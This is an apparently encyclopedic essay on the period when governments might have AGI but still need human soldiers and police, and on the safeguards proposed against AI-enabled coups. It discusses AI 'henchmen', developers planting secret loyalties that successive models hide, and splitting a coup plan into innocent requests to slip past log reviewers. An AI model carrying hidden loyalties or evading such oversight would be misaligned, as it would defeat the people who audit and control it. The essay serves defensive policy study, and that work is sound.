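# The interval between AGI and robotic enforcement as a window for safeguards

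## How rulers depend on soldiers and police, and what would end it

The window between AGI and robotic enforcement is a possible future period in which governments would have artificial general intelligence (AGI) but would still need soldiers, police and other people to apply force on their orders. AGI means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. It could plan a police operation, read a country's intercepted messages and draft the orders, but it might not be able to control a capable robot. Robotic enforcement means that machines can police a population and defeat armed opponents with the help of so few people that a refusal by those people would no longer matter. If AGI and robotic enforcement arrived at the same time, there would be no window.

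The central question about this period is what people can secure while rulers still need them. Some writers want to use the time to build safeguards, meaning laws, institutions, contracts and machine designs that would stop a small group from seizing or keeping power unlawfully. Others want to lengthen the period by slowing the spread of police and military robots. Sceptics expect little from it because they think it will be too short or that rulers will still need people for decades.

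### Why even a dictator needs people to obey

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought of how a few people might use AI to seize a state, starts from the premise that even dictators rely on others. Armies need personnel, ministries need civil servants and the economy needs workers, so power is spread among many people, whatever the ruler wants. Soldiers and police matter most in the interval between AGI and robotic enforcement, because a ruler turns to them when everyone else stops cooperating.

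*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how humanity could lose influence as AI gradually replaces people, describes two ways in which a government's reliance on soldiers and police restrains it. The first is that the security forces could overthrow the government, or stand aside while somebody else does, so it cannot antagonise them too much or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from. Nobody has to mutiny for this to work. A ruler who expects that conscripts would not tolerate the shelling of their home towns does not order it, and outsiders may never learn that he considered it.

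The other restraint is that soldiers and police can choose whether to carry out particular orders. A whole unit can stay in its barracks, or a single officer can pretend not to see a marcher walk past. Defection includes refusals like these, as well as desertion and switching sides.

Neither restraint is very strong. The first protects only the groups that supply the recruits, so a ruler who fills his guard from one region or ethnic group can more easily repress everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues concede that states that depended on people have nonetheless seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. They claim only that such states still left people some influence and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Dependence on enforcers limits misrule, but judging by history, rulers can do a great deal of harm within that limit.

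A government can also become less dependent on taxpayers while still depending on its military. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil revenue or other outside income. Citizens there take less part in politics, but the government still spends some of the money on keeping social elites and the military loyal. Similarly, AI might bring in the revenue and do the paperwork for a ruler inside the window, but he would still have to keep the army content.

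AI could weaken these restraints before robots can replace soldiers and police. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to make surveillance far wider and more accurate, and think it might let a state predict unrest and suppress it before it grows. A ruler would still need human enforcers, but he could use the same tools to identify and dismiss the officers most likely to disobey.

Robots would go further by replacing the enforcers. Forethought's main worry here is singular loyalty, in which an AI system obeys one person or small group over the law or the institution. In one of its scenarios, military officials buy robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. They train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, and in some circumstances the robots then carry out his illegal orders. Forethought does not think AI systems will obey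 leaders slavishly by default, and it expects real pressure to make them follow the law. So capable machines would free a ruler from the two restraints only if they obeyed him.

Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, argue that totalitarian regimes face a threat from their own militaries, and that autonomous systems would make these regimes less reliant on soldiers "who may one day challenge the regime's authority". They give this as a reason to expect Russia and China to push ahead with military AI. Their argument rests on incentives, and they cite no government that has bought robots to replace unreliable troops.

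### Why robots may lag behind AGI

Forethought mostly discusses AI that can do physical as well as cognitive work. The case for a window depends on pulling the two apart.

AI software can be copied, while robots have to be manufactured. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if each copy needs no more computation than a human brain. Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco startup that builds humanoid robots for industry and war, can make between 300 and 500 a year, according to *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Supply chains also make robots harder to build, since China dominates the production of robot parts. In July 2026 the United States banned most imports of new humanoid models, which forced Foundation to rework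 its sourcing.

Then there is the body. Foundation's robot, the Phantom, moves by means of some 20 motors, and a minor glitch can put any of them out of action. It is heavy and needs regular recharging, and nobody yet knows how well humanoids will cope with mud, dust and driving rain. A TIME reporter who visited the company, in an article reprinted as The Independent (Uganda)'s *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), watched a Phantom collapse with a crash more than once. (The founders did not flinch, which suggests that they were used to it.)

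Armies also take time to test and buy equipment. The US military requires legal review and realistic testing of autonomous weapons, and it has so far put very little money into humanoids by military standards. An Army competition for "militarized humanoid capabilities" offers up to ten finalists a trial with military experts and as much as $1.25 million for follow-on contracts.

A machine that can destroy a trench may be of little use for policing a city, where a government has to search flats, arrest particular people and tell rioters from passers-by, mostly indoors or in crowds. The International Committee of the Red Cross has cautioned that autonomous weapons may not reliably recognise even a surrender, because the judgement can depend on context, conduct and intent.

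AGI would shorten some of these delays. Forethought thinks that once AI automates research on software and hardware, many dangerous capabilities might appear at around the same time. It also cites a rough estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot could fall from about $18 an hour to less than $1 once production scales up. But Forethought also says that robots able to match people at every task still need significant technical progress. Even with a better design, a hundred thousand robots would still have to be built and deployed. Forecasts of the gap between AGI and robotic enforcement range from almost nothing to decades.

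### Armed robots in late 2026

Ukraine uses ground robots on an unprecedented scale. Its military's robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Defence Ministry figures in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The vast majority were simple supply runs through a strip near the front where small Russian attack drones have made ordinary vehicles too vulnerable. The figures come from a system that gives units points to spend on equipment for each successful mission, so units have a good reason to log every trip. Even so, more thorough logging alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold rise in nine months.

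Some of the robots do fight. Military analyst Mick Ryan traces their record in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (2026), starting with the battle of Lyptsi in December 2024, where Ukraine attacked with dozens of ground vehicles and aerial drones. Some of the vehicles cleared mines and some fired machine guns, and all needed human operators. In Operation Vivaldi, Ukraine's 2026 counter-offensive around the eastern town of Lyman, robots broke through obstacles, laid mines, fired grenade launchers and guarded flanks. Ryan judges that they supported the infantry and did not replace the older mix of troops and weapons. President Zelenskyy ordered 50,000 more ground robots in April.

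In early November 2026, Russian Telegram channels described an assault near Lyman by 28 armed ground robots. According to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, the channels claimed that two of the robots carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried a pair of anti-tank launchers each, and eight were meant to drive up to a position and explode. They also said Russian forces repelled the attack. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees that Russian drones won this time but thinks it will not matter much, because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. The details come from the Russian side, which had some reason to exaggerate both the threat and its success against it.

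Attacks that put no soldiers at the front still depend on soldiers, because human crews steer most of these vehicles from a distance and the vehicles' autonomy remains modest. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) describes a robot that drove nearly 20 kilometres without an operator's intervention, which a National Guard unit presented as a world first. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser beforehand and built a three-dimensional model of it. Driving this way is useful, but it is far from deciding whom to shoot. Aerial drones are further along, and some can finish an attack on their own when jamming cuts the radio link, but Paweł Wawrzyński, a Polish specialist, told Spider's Web that operators still normally control drones remotely.

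Humanoids are much less advanced than these small tracked and wheeled vehicles. Foundation has research contracts worth $24 million in total with the US Army, Navy and Air Force, and it sent two Phantoms to Ukraine in February 2026. The Marine Corps was due to try them in a course on breaching buildings, where the robots would learn to place explosives on doors. In May the company released footage of a Phantom loading a mortar. The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon* says that the robot "moves gingerly". LeBlanc, a co-founder, says the company is also talking to the Department of Homeland Security about patrols on the southern US border, which would be closer to police work than anything the robot does in Ukraine.

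The company's targets deserve some caution. By September 2026 it had deployed about ten humanoids, though it had earlier aimed to build 10,000 by the end of the year. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, called those earlier targets "pretty ambitious". According to DonanımHaber's *Savaş alanında yeni dönem*, a Turkish report of his interview with Euronews Next, the company now aims to build at least 40,000 robots a year by the end of 2027 and may start testing weapons use that year.

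China has the larger industry. Its manufacturers accounted for about 95% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, according to a BofA Global Research figure cited in a September 2026 Reuters analysis, which The Indian Express published in full as *From dance floor to war*. Reuters reviewed more than 100 procurement notices, academic studies, patents and other records, and found that Chinese military institutions were testing humanoids against battlefield requirements and trying to buy robots and training technology. It found no evidence that China had deployed an armed humanoid with an operational unit. The purchases were small. A May 2025 tender sought a single humanoid, and a June 2026 budget of about $300,000 was for a system to collect and label training data. Open records reveal little about secret programmes, so the finding is a lower bound on Chinese activity.

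Some of the records bear directly on enforcement. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, the Chinese military's main research university, modelled an assault in which six robots and a group of troops clear a building room by room, using equipment the researchers expected to be available within five to ten years. They did not specify what weapons the robots would carry or how the robots would treat civilians. The organisers of a June 2025 competition at the same university envisaged robots that would carry out identity checks, discipline inspections and security patrols at military bases, which would amount to using machines to police soldiers. *Robot Soldiers In The Making?* (Sruti, December 2026) reported that China had unveiled a military humanoid for reconnaissance, combat engineering and hazardous work.

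Norinco, a Chinese state arms maker, sells its Fuxi humanoid robot with a system that lets a person control it remotely. This avoids the hardest problem in humanoid robotics, which is getting the machine to make its own decisions. For now, the human operator could still refuse orders. But AGI software might replace the operator, and then all a regime would still need is enough durable robots.

### Why dependence would end by degrees

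Rulers will stop needing human enforcers gradually. Suppose that holding a country takes the work of N enforcers, that the regime employs E of them, and that machines can do the work of M people. As long as M is smaller than N, the regime can survive if up to a share 1 − (N − M)/E of its enforcers refuse orders.

Without machines, a hypothetical regime that needs 100,000 enforcers and employs 120,000 is in trouble if more than 20,000 of them, or about 17%, refuse orders. If machines do the work of 50,000 people, the regime can lose 70,000 enforcers, or about 58%. Refusal still matters, but it has to be far more widespread and is much harder to organise. The regime could instead cut its human force to a smaller, more carefully chosen one. Once machines can do the work of all 100,000, refusal no longer matters. This calculation leaves out enforcers who change sides. They hurt a ruler more than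 those who only refuse, because they also strengthen his opponents.

Enforcement includes many kinds of work, and robots will take over some of them long before others. In Ukraine, carrying supplies has been the first job to shift to robots, while searches and arrests among civilians will probably shift late. A ruler also needs the cooperation of mechanics and remote operators, even if they never see a crowd.

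The number of enforcers a power-seeker needs also depends on his goal. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Someone planning a coup could therefore stop needing most human soldiers well before a government could police a whole country without them. A few thousand dependable machines around the capital might be enough to take power but far too few to control the provinces afterward.

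## The case for acting while people still hold leverage

As long as a ruler needs soldiers and police, they can ask for something in return for obeying him. The people they would refuse to shoot gain some bargaining power too. Anyone who expects to lose that power has a reason to use it first. The argument for treating the window as a time to bargain has four steps:

1. Rulers need human enforcers, so the cooperation of enforcers is valuable to them.
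2. Robotic enforcement will make that cooperation worth very little, probably for good.
3. A ruler keeps a promise only while he has a reason to, so promises he makes to win cooperation will lapse once he can do without it.
4. Whatever people win during the window should therefore take a form that lasts without further bargaining, such as a law, an independent institution or a limit on what the machines will do.

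No single author makes the whole argument, which combines claims about machines from writers on AI with reasoning about promises from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who developed a theory of why dictatorships turn into democracies.

The bargaining can also happen in a parliament, without direct talks between generals and a president. Its members might refuse to pay for police robots until the law limits who can command them, knowing that today's human police would not help the president shut parliament down.

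### Why people with passing power ask for institutions

In *Our Argument*, a chapter of their book on dictatorship and democracy, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) explain why the poor majority in an undemocratic country would ask for the vote when it is strong enough to force the rich to share their wealth. Their answer separates two kinds of power. Formal (de jure) power comes from rules, as when a party governs Britain because it won an election. Actual (de facto) power comes from what a group can do to others by force. Acemoglu (2026), in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, still starts from this distinction, and notes that citizens without formal power have a say in politics because they can riot or rebel.

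People can rarely sustain a threat to rebel. They have to organise despite the personal risk and keep up their momentum, and the government has to be unable to crush them with the army. This last condition makes the theory relevant to the interval before robotic enforcement, because a government with enough obedient machines could always crush them.

A majority that expects to weaken wants new institutions to lock in its gains. It wouldn't need them if it expected to stay strong, because it could demand better policies every year. Acemoglu and Robinson quote J. R. Stephens, who campaigned in the 1830s for British working men to have the vote. He called the vote "a knife and fork question", meaning that every working man had a right to a good coat, a roof and a dinner. Having the vote could let working men keep securing these things, which protest might have won for only a year.

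The rich would rather hand over money than power, but they face a commitment problem. Nobody believes their promise of future payments, because they will have the means and the motive to break it once the danger of revolution has passed. They can solve this by extending the vote, which gives the decision to the people who want the payments. The majority usually accept, because a revolution would destroy much of the wealth they hope to share.

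Rulers can also choose repression. South Africa's white government held off democracy for decades by force, and the Argentine military regimes of the 1960s and 1970s killed thousands of people. But repression destroys lives and property, can bring sanctions and may set off the revolution it was meant to prevent. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that democracy arises when people do not believe the elite's promises and repression is too costly. If AI makes surveillance cheap and machines do not refuse orders, repression becomes less costly for rulers, and they have less reason to concede anything.

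The historical evidence for the theory includes politicians' own statements. When Earl Grey presented his electoral reform to the British Parliament in 1831, he said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In Sweden, crowds surrounded the chamber during the final vote on the reform of 1866, and a strike preceded the reform of 1909. These cases show that elites feared revolt, but they might have made some concessions even without that fear.

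Grey's reform also shows how a ruler can weaken demands for change by conceding only a little. He told Parliament that nobody was more opposed to universal suffrage than he was. One historian whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote thinks the reform left working people powerless to press for more, because it won over their middle-class allies. A ruler during the window could similarly satisfy his officers and give everyone else nothing.

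*A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) offers a rival theory that does not depend on the threat of revolt. In its model, elections emerge because they are the best way for members of a ruling elite to share power. If many democracies began this way, people might keep elections even after losing the ability to rebel. But members of the elite would still need rivals strong enough to make sharing power worthwhile, and Forethought fears that a few people could end up with far more capable AI than everyone else.

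### What a promise is worth

Some simple arithmetic shows why a promise can be good enough at one time and useless at another. The numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose a ruler offers his people a concession worth 1 a year. They value next year's concession at 0.9 of this year's, the one after that at 0.81, and so on. An institution that guarantees the concession every year is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 to them.

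A ruler's promise of yearly payments is worth less than guaranteed payments, because the ruler will pay only in years when people could revolt. They can revolt this year, and in each later year they can do so with probability q. This year's payment is worth 1, and the later payments would together be worth 9 if they were certain, so the promise is worth 1 + 9q.

Suppose a revolt is worth 4 to the people, after allowing for the deaths and damage. They will accept the promise if 1 + 9q is at least 4, so q must be at least 1/3. If they can expect to be able to revolt in half of all future years, the promise is worth 5.5 and they don't need an institution. If they can expect to be able to revolt in only one year in ten, it is worth 1.9, and a ruler who wants to avoid a revolt has to offer something that lasts. As robotic enforcement pushes q towards 0, the value of the promise falls towards 1,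 which is just this year's payment.

People who can often threaten the ruler can manage without an institution. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) reaches the same result in a fuller model, where revolt is more tempting in recessions because people have less income to lose from turmoil. In each period, the rich set a tax that redistributes some of their income and decide whether to extend the vote, and then the poor decide whether to revolt. The more often recessions occur, the more easily the rich can avoid democracy, because the poor know that the next recession will soon bring the payments back. The frequency of recessions corresponds to q.

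An institution resolves the conflict only if a revolt is worth more than the promise but no more than 10. If AI let the police arrest organisers before anybody gathered, a revolt might be worth 0.5 instead of 4, and one year's payment would be more than enough to buy people off. People could therefore lose their leverage before robots replaced any police officers.

### Why waiting is risky

Suppose instead that people can revolt every year until robotic enforcement arrives, and never after that. With five years left, counting the current one, the ruler's promise is worth about 4.1, slightly more than a revolt. With four years left, it is worth about 3.4, which is less than a revolt. People would therefore accept promises for most of a long window and start to insist on an institution only near the end.

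Waiting does harm only because nobody knows when the window will close. Suppose a year's concession is worth 1 and people could get an institution worth 10 today, but there is a 10% chance that the window will close before they can ask again next year. If they wait, they get 1 now and a 90% chance of something worth 9 in today's terms, for an expected total of 9.1. They lose 0.9 for each year of delay, which is nearly a whole year's concession. If the chance of closing is h, they lose 9h.

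One reason to wait is that an institution that lasts will preserve its designers' mistakes. Forethought is quite uncertain about which rules would best prevent AI-enabled coups, and it warns that overly cautious ones could reduce productivity so much that a power-seeker would find them easier to remove. If AI is changing quickly, a rule written next year may be much better than one written now. Acting early is better only when the risk of losing the chance outweighs the benefit of knowing more.

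### When the bargainers are soldiers and police

Acemoglu and Robinson describe a bargain between citizens and an elite. In the interval between AGI and robotic enforcement, a much smaller group may hold most of the leverage. AGI could do the work of civil servants, engineers and accountants, so a strike by them would no longer hurt the government much. Soldiers and police would still be hard to replace, but they might not use their leverage on behalf of the public.

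A ruler could pay soldiers more, but the raise would last only until robots took over their jobs. Like other citizens, the former soldiers would then be unable to coerce anyone, and would depend on the ruler's goodwill for their pensions. Soldiers therefore have good reason to want independent courts that could force the government to pay them, and those courts might protect other people as well.

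But an officer might prefer to take land or company shares. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that transferring assets, as in land reform, can have lasting political effects if the transfer is hard to reverse. In their example the assets go to the poor and make society more equal, whereas giving land to officers would bring them a lasting benefit and do nothing for civilians. An army strong enough to dictate terms to a ruler is also strong enough to replace him with one of its own generals, who would be little better.

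In the best version of the argument for bargaining, legislatures, courts, unions and voters make the demands, and soldiers only have to be unwilling to use force against them. Soldiers would have to do much less than if they made the demands themselves. But this works only if the ruler believes soldiers would refuse and has not already dismissed the ones who might.

The window also differs from the theory in that lost leverage may never come back, which makes the case for acting more urgent. In *Political Economy Lecture 8* (Acemoglu, 2019), the strength of the threat rises and falls with people's ability to organise, so a movement that fails in one decade may get another chance in the next.

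It also makes the theory less reliable for predicting whether the gains will last. Acemoglu and Robinson think democracies tend to persist partly because parties and trade unions grow up around them and will fight to keep them, and partly because the majority may gain more control over the military. Both reasons depend on people still having some actual power. *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) describes a move to democracy as a change in who holds formal power, which leaves open whether formal power could restrain a ruler who no longer needed enforcers.

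### Who holds which part of the argument

The first half of the argument comes from Forethought's account of why rulers need people and how AI could change that. Forethought also notes that laws are harder to pass than company policies but also harder to remove. It acknowledges that a determined leader could remove many safeguards, but thinks neither side could remove some of them alone, such as the terms of a contract between a government and an AI company.

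Forethought, however, wants safeguards in place by the time AI can first meaningfully help with a coup, and it does not base this deadline on robots arriving later than AGI. Some of its scenarios need no robots. In one, a head of state uses AI to win landslide elections, watch the population and prosecute opponents, until he can dissolve the legislature. If AI makes this possible by the time AGI arrives, safeguards that are ready only at the end of the window between AGI and robotic enforcement will be too late.

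In an appendix, Forethought tentatively suggests a firm rule that AI weapons must not fire on a country's own citizens, so that only the human army could deal with an insurrection. It also wants employees of AI companies to keep their influence over AI development even after machines could replace them. These proposals would use rules to preserve people's leverage, whereas the bargaining argument is that people will lose it and should get something for it first.

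Forethought also gives leaders a reason to agree to safeguards that doesn't depend on threats. Nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people benefit from rules that would stop anyone from doing so. This reason may also expire, because a leader who can see that he is ahead of his rivals has much less to gain from limiting his own power.

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, supports the claim that cooperation will lose its value. It links democracy to military technology, arguing that armoured horsemen favoured autocrats and that guns later favoured governments that could mobilise large numbers of people. It suggests that states may no longer need to be popular to make weapons, and that robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would balk at. The post does not propose a bargain. Others in online debates about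 AI warn more insistently that neither a strike nor an uprising will work once machines guard the state.

The history in the post is open to doubt. One commenter pointed out that pikes, longbows and gunpowder had clearly overtaken cavalry by about 1500, yet democracy had not followed. Weapons may have helped make democracy possible without being enough to bring it about. If so, losing the mass army would not necessarily end it.

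Another commenter argued that popular consent would still matter to a ruler with robots. On this view, no number of robots can secure a country's mines and factories against a truly hostile population unless the ruler is willing to kill or expel the inhabitants, so a ruler who is unwilling has to persuade them that his government is legitimate. If that is right, ordinary people would keep some leverage over such a ruler even after soldiers and police had lost theirs.

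## The safeguards proposed for the window

The argument for bargaining does not cover what people should ask for. Most of the concrete proposals come from Forethought and from legal scholars who want AI systems to obey the law even when their owners don't want them to.

These proposals would replace informal restraints on rulers, which automation may remove, with written rules for the machines and formal powers for particular people. Today, a soldier who refuses to shoot, a clerk who leaks a memo and an engineer who refuses to build a back door all restrain rulers, although no statute gives them that job. In the book *Liberty by Design*, Fisher (2025), a programmer, calls such restraints "implicit guardrails" and expects automation to remove them. Fisher warns that new statutes alone would not be enough, because legislators and judges without AI of their own could not keep up with an executive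 that had it.

A safeguard is worth its cost only if it closes some route to power. Forethought describes four routes that run through military AI:

- A leader could obtain machines that obey him alone.
- A developer could hide a loyalty to himself in machines that seem to serve the state.
- Someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else could take over machines that other people command.
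- Someone far ahead in automated weapons research could build a private force in secret.

A head of state could also remove the limits on his office one by one, without any robots.

### Machines that follow the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that AI agents should serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They define AI agents as systems that can do anything an expert can do at a computer. This definition excludes robots, so the proposal suits the window before robotic enforcement. An AI agent working for a government might open prosecutions, read tax records, fly drones remotely or send commands to human soldiers.

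The alternative is what they call an AI henchman, which obeys the law only to keep its boss out of trouble. It avoids crimes that the police would probably detect, much as a drug smuggler obeys the speed limit, but commits others when they benefit its boss. Unlike a human accomplice, it has no reason to betray its boss for a lighter sentence.

In one scenario, set in 2032, a president fighting for re-election orders a team of military cyber agents to assassinate her opponent. The killing would be murder under military law. But since the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Trump v. United States*, a president might believe that nobody could prosecute her for giving the order, though lawyers dispute that reading. An agent that considered only its principal's legal exposure would then have little reason to refuse, while one that treated the killing itself as forbidden would still do so.

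Existing law relies on a human being in the job, so automation removes an official's fear of punishment as well as his conscience. Another example is a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop an inmate's medicine, permanently damaging the inmate's eyesight. Even if the state itself is immune, the inmate can sue the warden personally under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably cover the damages. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, the inmate has nobody to sue, because the statute applies only to "persons".

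O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to put the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law first, and they accept that an agent might sometimes take an action that could turn out to be illegal. They want the law to impose duties on agents without giving them rights. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical review of the proposal, Hernandez Delgado (2025) points to a legal precedent in Spain for this arrangement.

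Developers would have to train agents to follow the law, and legislatures would have to require it. Anyone who wanted to use an agent in government would first have to show that it did so. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, insist that this check should cover cases where someone tells the agent to break the law. Fines and lawsuits afterwards would be less effective, since immunity rules often protect officials. The rule would hinder a leader who wanted a workforce loyal only to him, and would make every other route harder too.

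Law-following AI gives up some usefulness. O'Keefe and colleagues describe each legal constraint as a tax on the user's goals, and they expect a healthy market for AI that would break the law for its users if governments do nothing. The research is also at an early stage. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report on a meeting of more than forty scholars in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, but do not claim that the scholars reached a consensus.

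Requiring AI systems to obey the law also leaves gaps, because some steps towards a coup are legal. Forethought thinks hiding a loyalty in an AI system may be one of them. It wants developers to explicitly forbid AI systems from helping with such steps in the model specification, a document that describes how an AI system should behave and that the developer trains it to follow. This rule would still miss a plan broken into innocent-looking pieces, such as a week of lobbying advice followed by a search for flaws in a ministry's network. Forethought therefore also wants developers to keep logs, have people review them for patterns, and set up systems to alert independent bodies when anyone asks for help with a coup.

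### Dividing command

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's study, discussed it with Filan in the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He said that under current US law it might be completely legal to program military robots to follow only the commander-in-chief. If so, training robots to obey the law would do little to stop the commander-in-chief from using them, and legislators would have to change the law on who may command them.

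Forethought suggests two ways to divide control of an automated army. In the first, each junior officer controls a small group of machines, and a general can command a large force only through these officers, so people in the chain of command could still refuse orders. In the second, a large force can act as a unit, but several people must approve its orders. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. Under either design, defence ministries would have to accept somewhat slower operations.

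How much speed they lose depends on the details. Suppose, for illustration, that each official would back an unlawful order with probability 1/3, and that staff could reach each one in time for a real emergency with probability 0.9. Suppose also that the officials decide independently and always approve lawful orders.

| Approval needed | Unlawful order goes through | Urgent lawful order goes through |
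|---|---|---|
| One official | 33% | 90% |
| All of three officials | 4% | 73% |
| Any three of five | 21% | 99% |
| Any four of five | 5% | 92% |

Requiring approval from four out of five people works better than relying on a single official on both counts, so a well-designed rule need not make an army slower. But this depends on the five being independent. If a head of state chose all of them for their loyalty, the rule would stop nothing, so different bodies should choose them.

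The limit on how much of the force one person commands also has to be lower than the share a coup would require. Davidson told Filan that a loyal tenth could be enough if the other nine-tenths were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. In that case, dividing the machines equally among four generals would look balanced but give each of them more than he needed.

### Suppliers and audits

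Dividing command fails if the machines secretly obey someone outside it. Forethought calls this a secret loyalty and thinks company executives are the most likely to create one. Once AI does most AI research, an executive could have one generation of systems hide the loyalty in the next, so the tampering might be several generations old by the time an army inspected a robot.

Auditors looking for hidden aims would need access to a model's inner workings, its training data and ideally the code used to train it. Developers could make tampering harder by splitting the work among separate human teams. They could also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that any later change could be detected. These measures slow research, and companies may resist handing over trade secrets. As a fallback, Forethought suggests that a company's own staff audit with full access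 while outsiders audit with less. This is weaker because the company's leaders are the main suspects.

Governments can also buy robots from several suppliers so that no single supplier could subvert enough machines for a coup. Four robot manufacturers would be no safer than one if they all used the same AI company's systems to design and steer their robots, so the AI also has to come from more than one company. Davidson proposes that two developers' systems check each other for hidden loyalties, and that each robot run both, with one controlling it and the other able to shut it down. Buying from a second developer may mean accepting a worse product. Checks matter most when one company is far ahead, but then there may be no rival able to check its work.

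Variety also helps against hackers, because machines that run the same software may share the same flaws. Forethought wants governments and AI companies to use the strongest hacking tools on their own critical systems, to find and repair weaknesses before anyone else can exploit them. Several people would have to watch this work, since someone who finds a flaw could exploit it instead of repairing it.

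To prevent hidden weapons programmes, Forethought would require government supervision of any private company developing weapons that could enable a coup, and would have both the executive and the legislature oversee the government's own programmes. Inspectors would judge a factory by what it could make. A delivery-drone factory would need close attention if its owner could quickly and quietly switch it to making armed drones. This could burden ordinary robot makers with military-style inspections.

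### Giving legislatures the same advice

During the window, a would-be dictator's main new advantage would probably be better advice. AI could tell him which judge to win over, which statute has a loophole and how each faction will vote. Forethought therefore wants strategic AI to be widely available, ideally to the public. If that is too dangerous, it proposes that developers give trusted outsiders, including members of every major party, the same access as the head of state.

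Legislatures would also need technical staff who could understand and question what AI companies report to them. Fisher thinks AI would let parliaments and courts examine far more government activity than they can now, while people still made the decisions. A parliamentary committee could use its own AI system to read every emergency decree on the day it appeared. Parliament would have to pay for this, and the executive and the AI companies would have to share information. Such access would help block the gradual removal of checks, which can happen without armed machines.

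Wider access means more leaks, so Forethought would restrict military capabilities to a few government bodies and give hacking tools first to those who defend critical systems. It is also wary of merging AI development into one national project. A merger could make the technology easier to protect from spies, but it would leave no independent developer to check the project's systems or offer opponents comparable advice.

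### A head of state closes the legislature

Suppose a cyberattack blacks out the capital of a democracy. The head of state declares an emergency and announces that terrorists have infiltrated the parliament's staff. He orders a brigade of 2,000 armed robots, with a few hundred human officers and technicians, to clear the building and keep everyone out until further notice. Parliament was due to vote the next morning on whether to end the emergency. The constitution lets him deploy troops in an emergency but not close parliament.

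The rules would matter before any robot moved. The head of state's AI adviser should refuse if he asks how to prevent the vote. But he could instead ask for a list of threats to public buildings and a draft evacuation order, both ordinary tasks. A reviewer reading the logs might connect the requests, perhaps a week too late. Parliament's own advisers could do more by examining the claim about infiltrators overnight and telling members how strong the evidence was.

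Another safeguard is divided command, in which an order has to pass through human officers or win several approvals, and a court may be able to veto it. But governments most want shortcuts in a genuine emergency. In the assassination scenario that O'Keefe and colleagues describe, some AI advisers can pass the president's orders directly to the armed forces if she cannot reach her defence secretary. A leader could use such a backup to avoid officials who might object, so it should need as many approvals as the normal channel, from a list of substitutes if necessary.

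If the order reaches the robots, they have to judge whether it is lawful. An order to arrest members so that they miss a vote is an easy case. An order to protect them by keeping them outside is much harder, and there is no obviously safe way to have a machine read the law. Forethought considers three:

- The robots could follow what the people who wrote the rules intended, but those people might have had intentions that nobody else could see.
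- They could defer to an official body such as a court, but then the judges could stage a coup.
- They could interpret the text themselves, but a clever lawyer might have found a loophole in the emergency statute.

Davidson suggested to Filan that the robots could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. This would guard against corrupt judges, but the robots would have to tell good faith from bad during a crisis, and honest judges might also disagree.

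A narrow rule would work better here. Parliament could require that no government machine keep members out of their building without the presiding officer's consent, whichever emergency law the government cited. The robots would then need to check only whether the presiding officer had agreed. Forethought's most confident advice on ambiguity is to put a great deal of effort into finding awkward cases beforehand, even absurd ones, and testing the machines on them. Closing a parliament is an obvious case to test, but a later plotter might use another method, such as cutting off the building's electricity.

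Rules that keep other machines out of the dispute would not protect parliament, because the head of state would win if this brigade obeyed and all the others stood still. An emergency shutdown switch could help if it did not depend on the robots' learned behaviour, as Forethought recommends. But a head of state who held the switch could disable the brigades that might defend parliament, and a speaker who held it alone could disable the army. Giving each brigade's switch to a different holder would limit the damage either could do.

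During the window, most soldiers and police would still be human, and some could stand between the robots and the legislature. A delay of a few hours might decide the outcome, because legislators would have time to meet elsewhere and officers would have time to learn that their colleagues also objected. Once robots do the enforcing, the same delay would help much less.

Filan raised with Davidson a drawback of machines that faithfully obey the law. The United States began with an illegal break from Britain, and some illegal breakaways may be good in the long run. Machines that always enforced existing law would have defended the British Crown. Davidson conceded that even a careful version of legal obedience might lock in too much. He suggested telling machines to weigh everyone's interests wisely in constitutional crises, but that would give them the discretion that the narrow rule about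 parliament is meant to avoid.

### Would armed machines that refuse orders lose wars?

Military commanders may object that a weapon that can refuse orders may fail when they need it. Forces under fire have no time for legal analysis, and an enemy could learn to trigger refusals, for instance by making a missile launcher look like an ambulance. Forethought acknowledges that people may be reluctant to trust machines with such judgements. Today's military AI only follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for legality.

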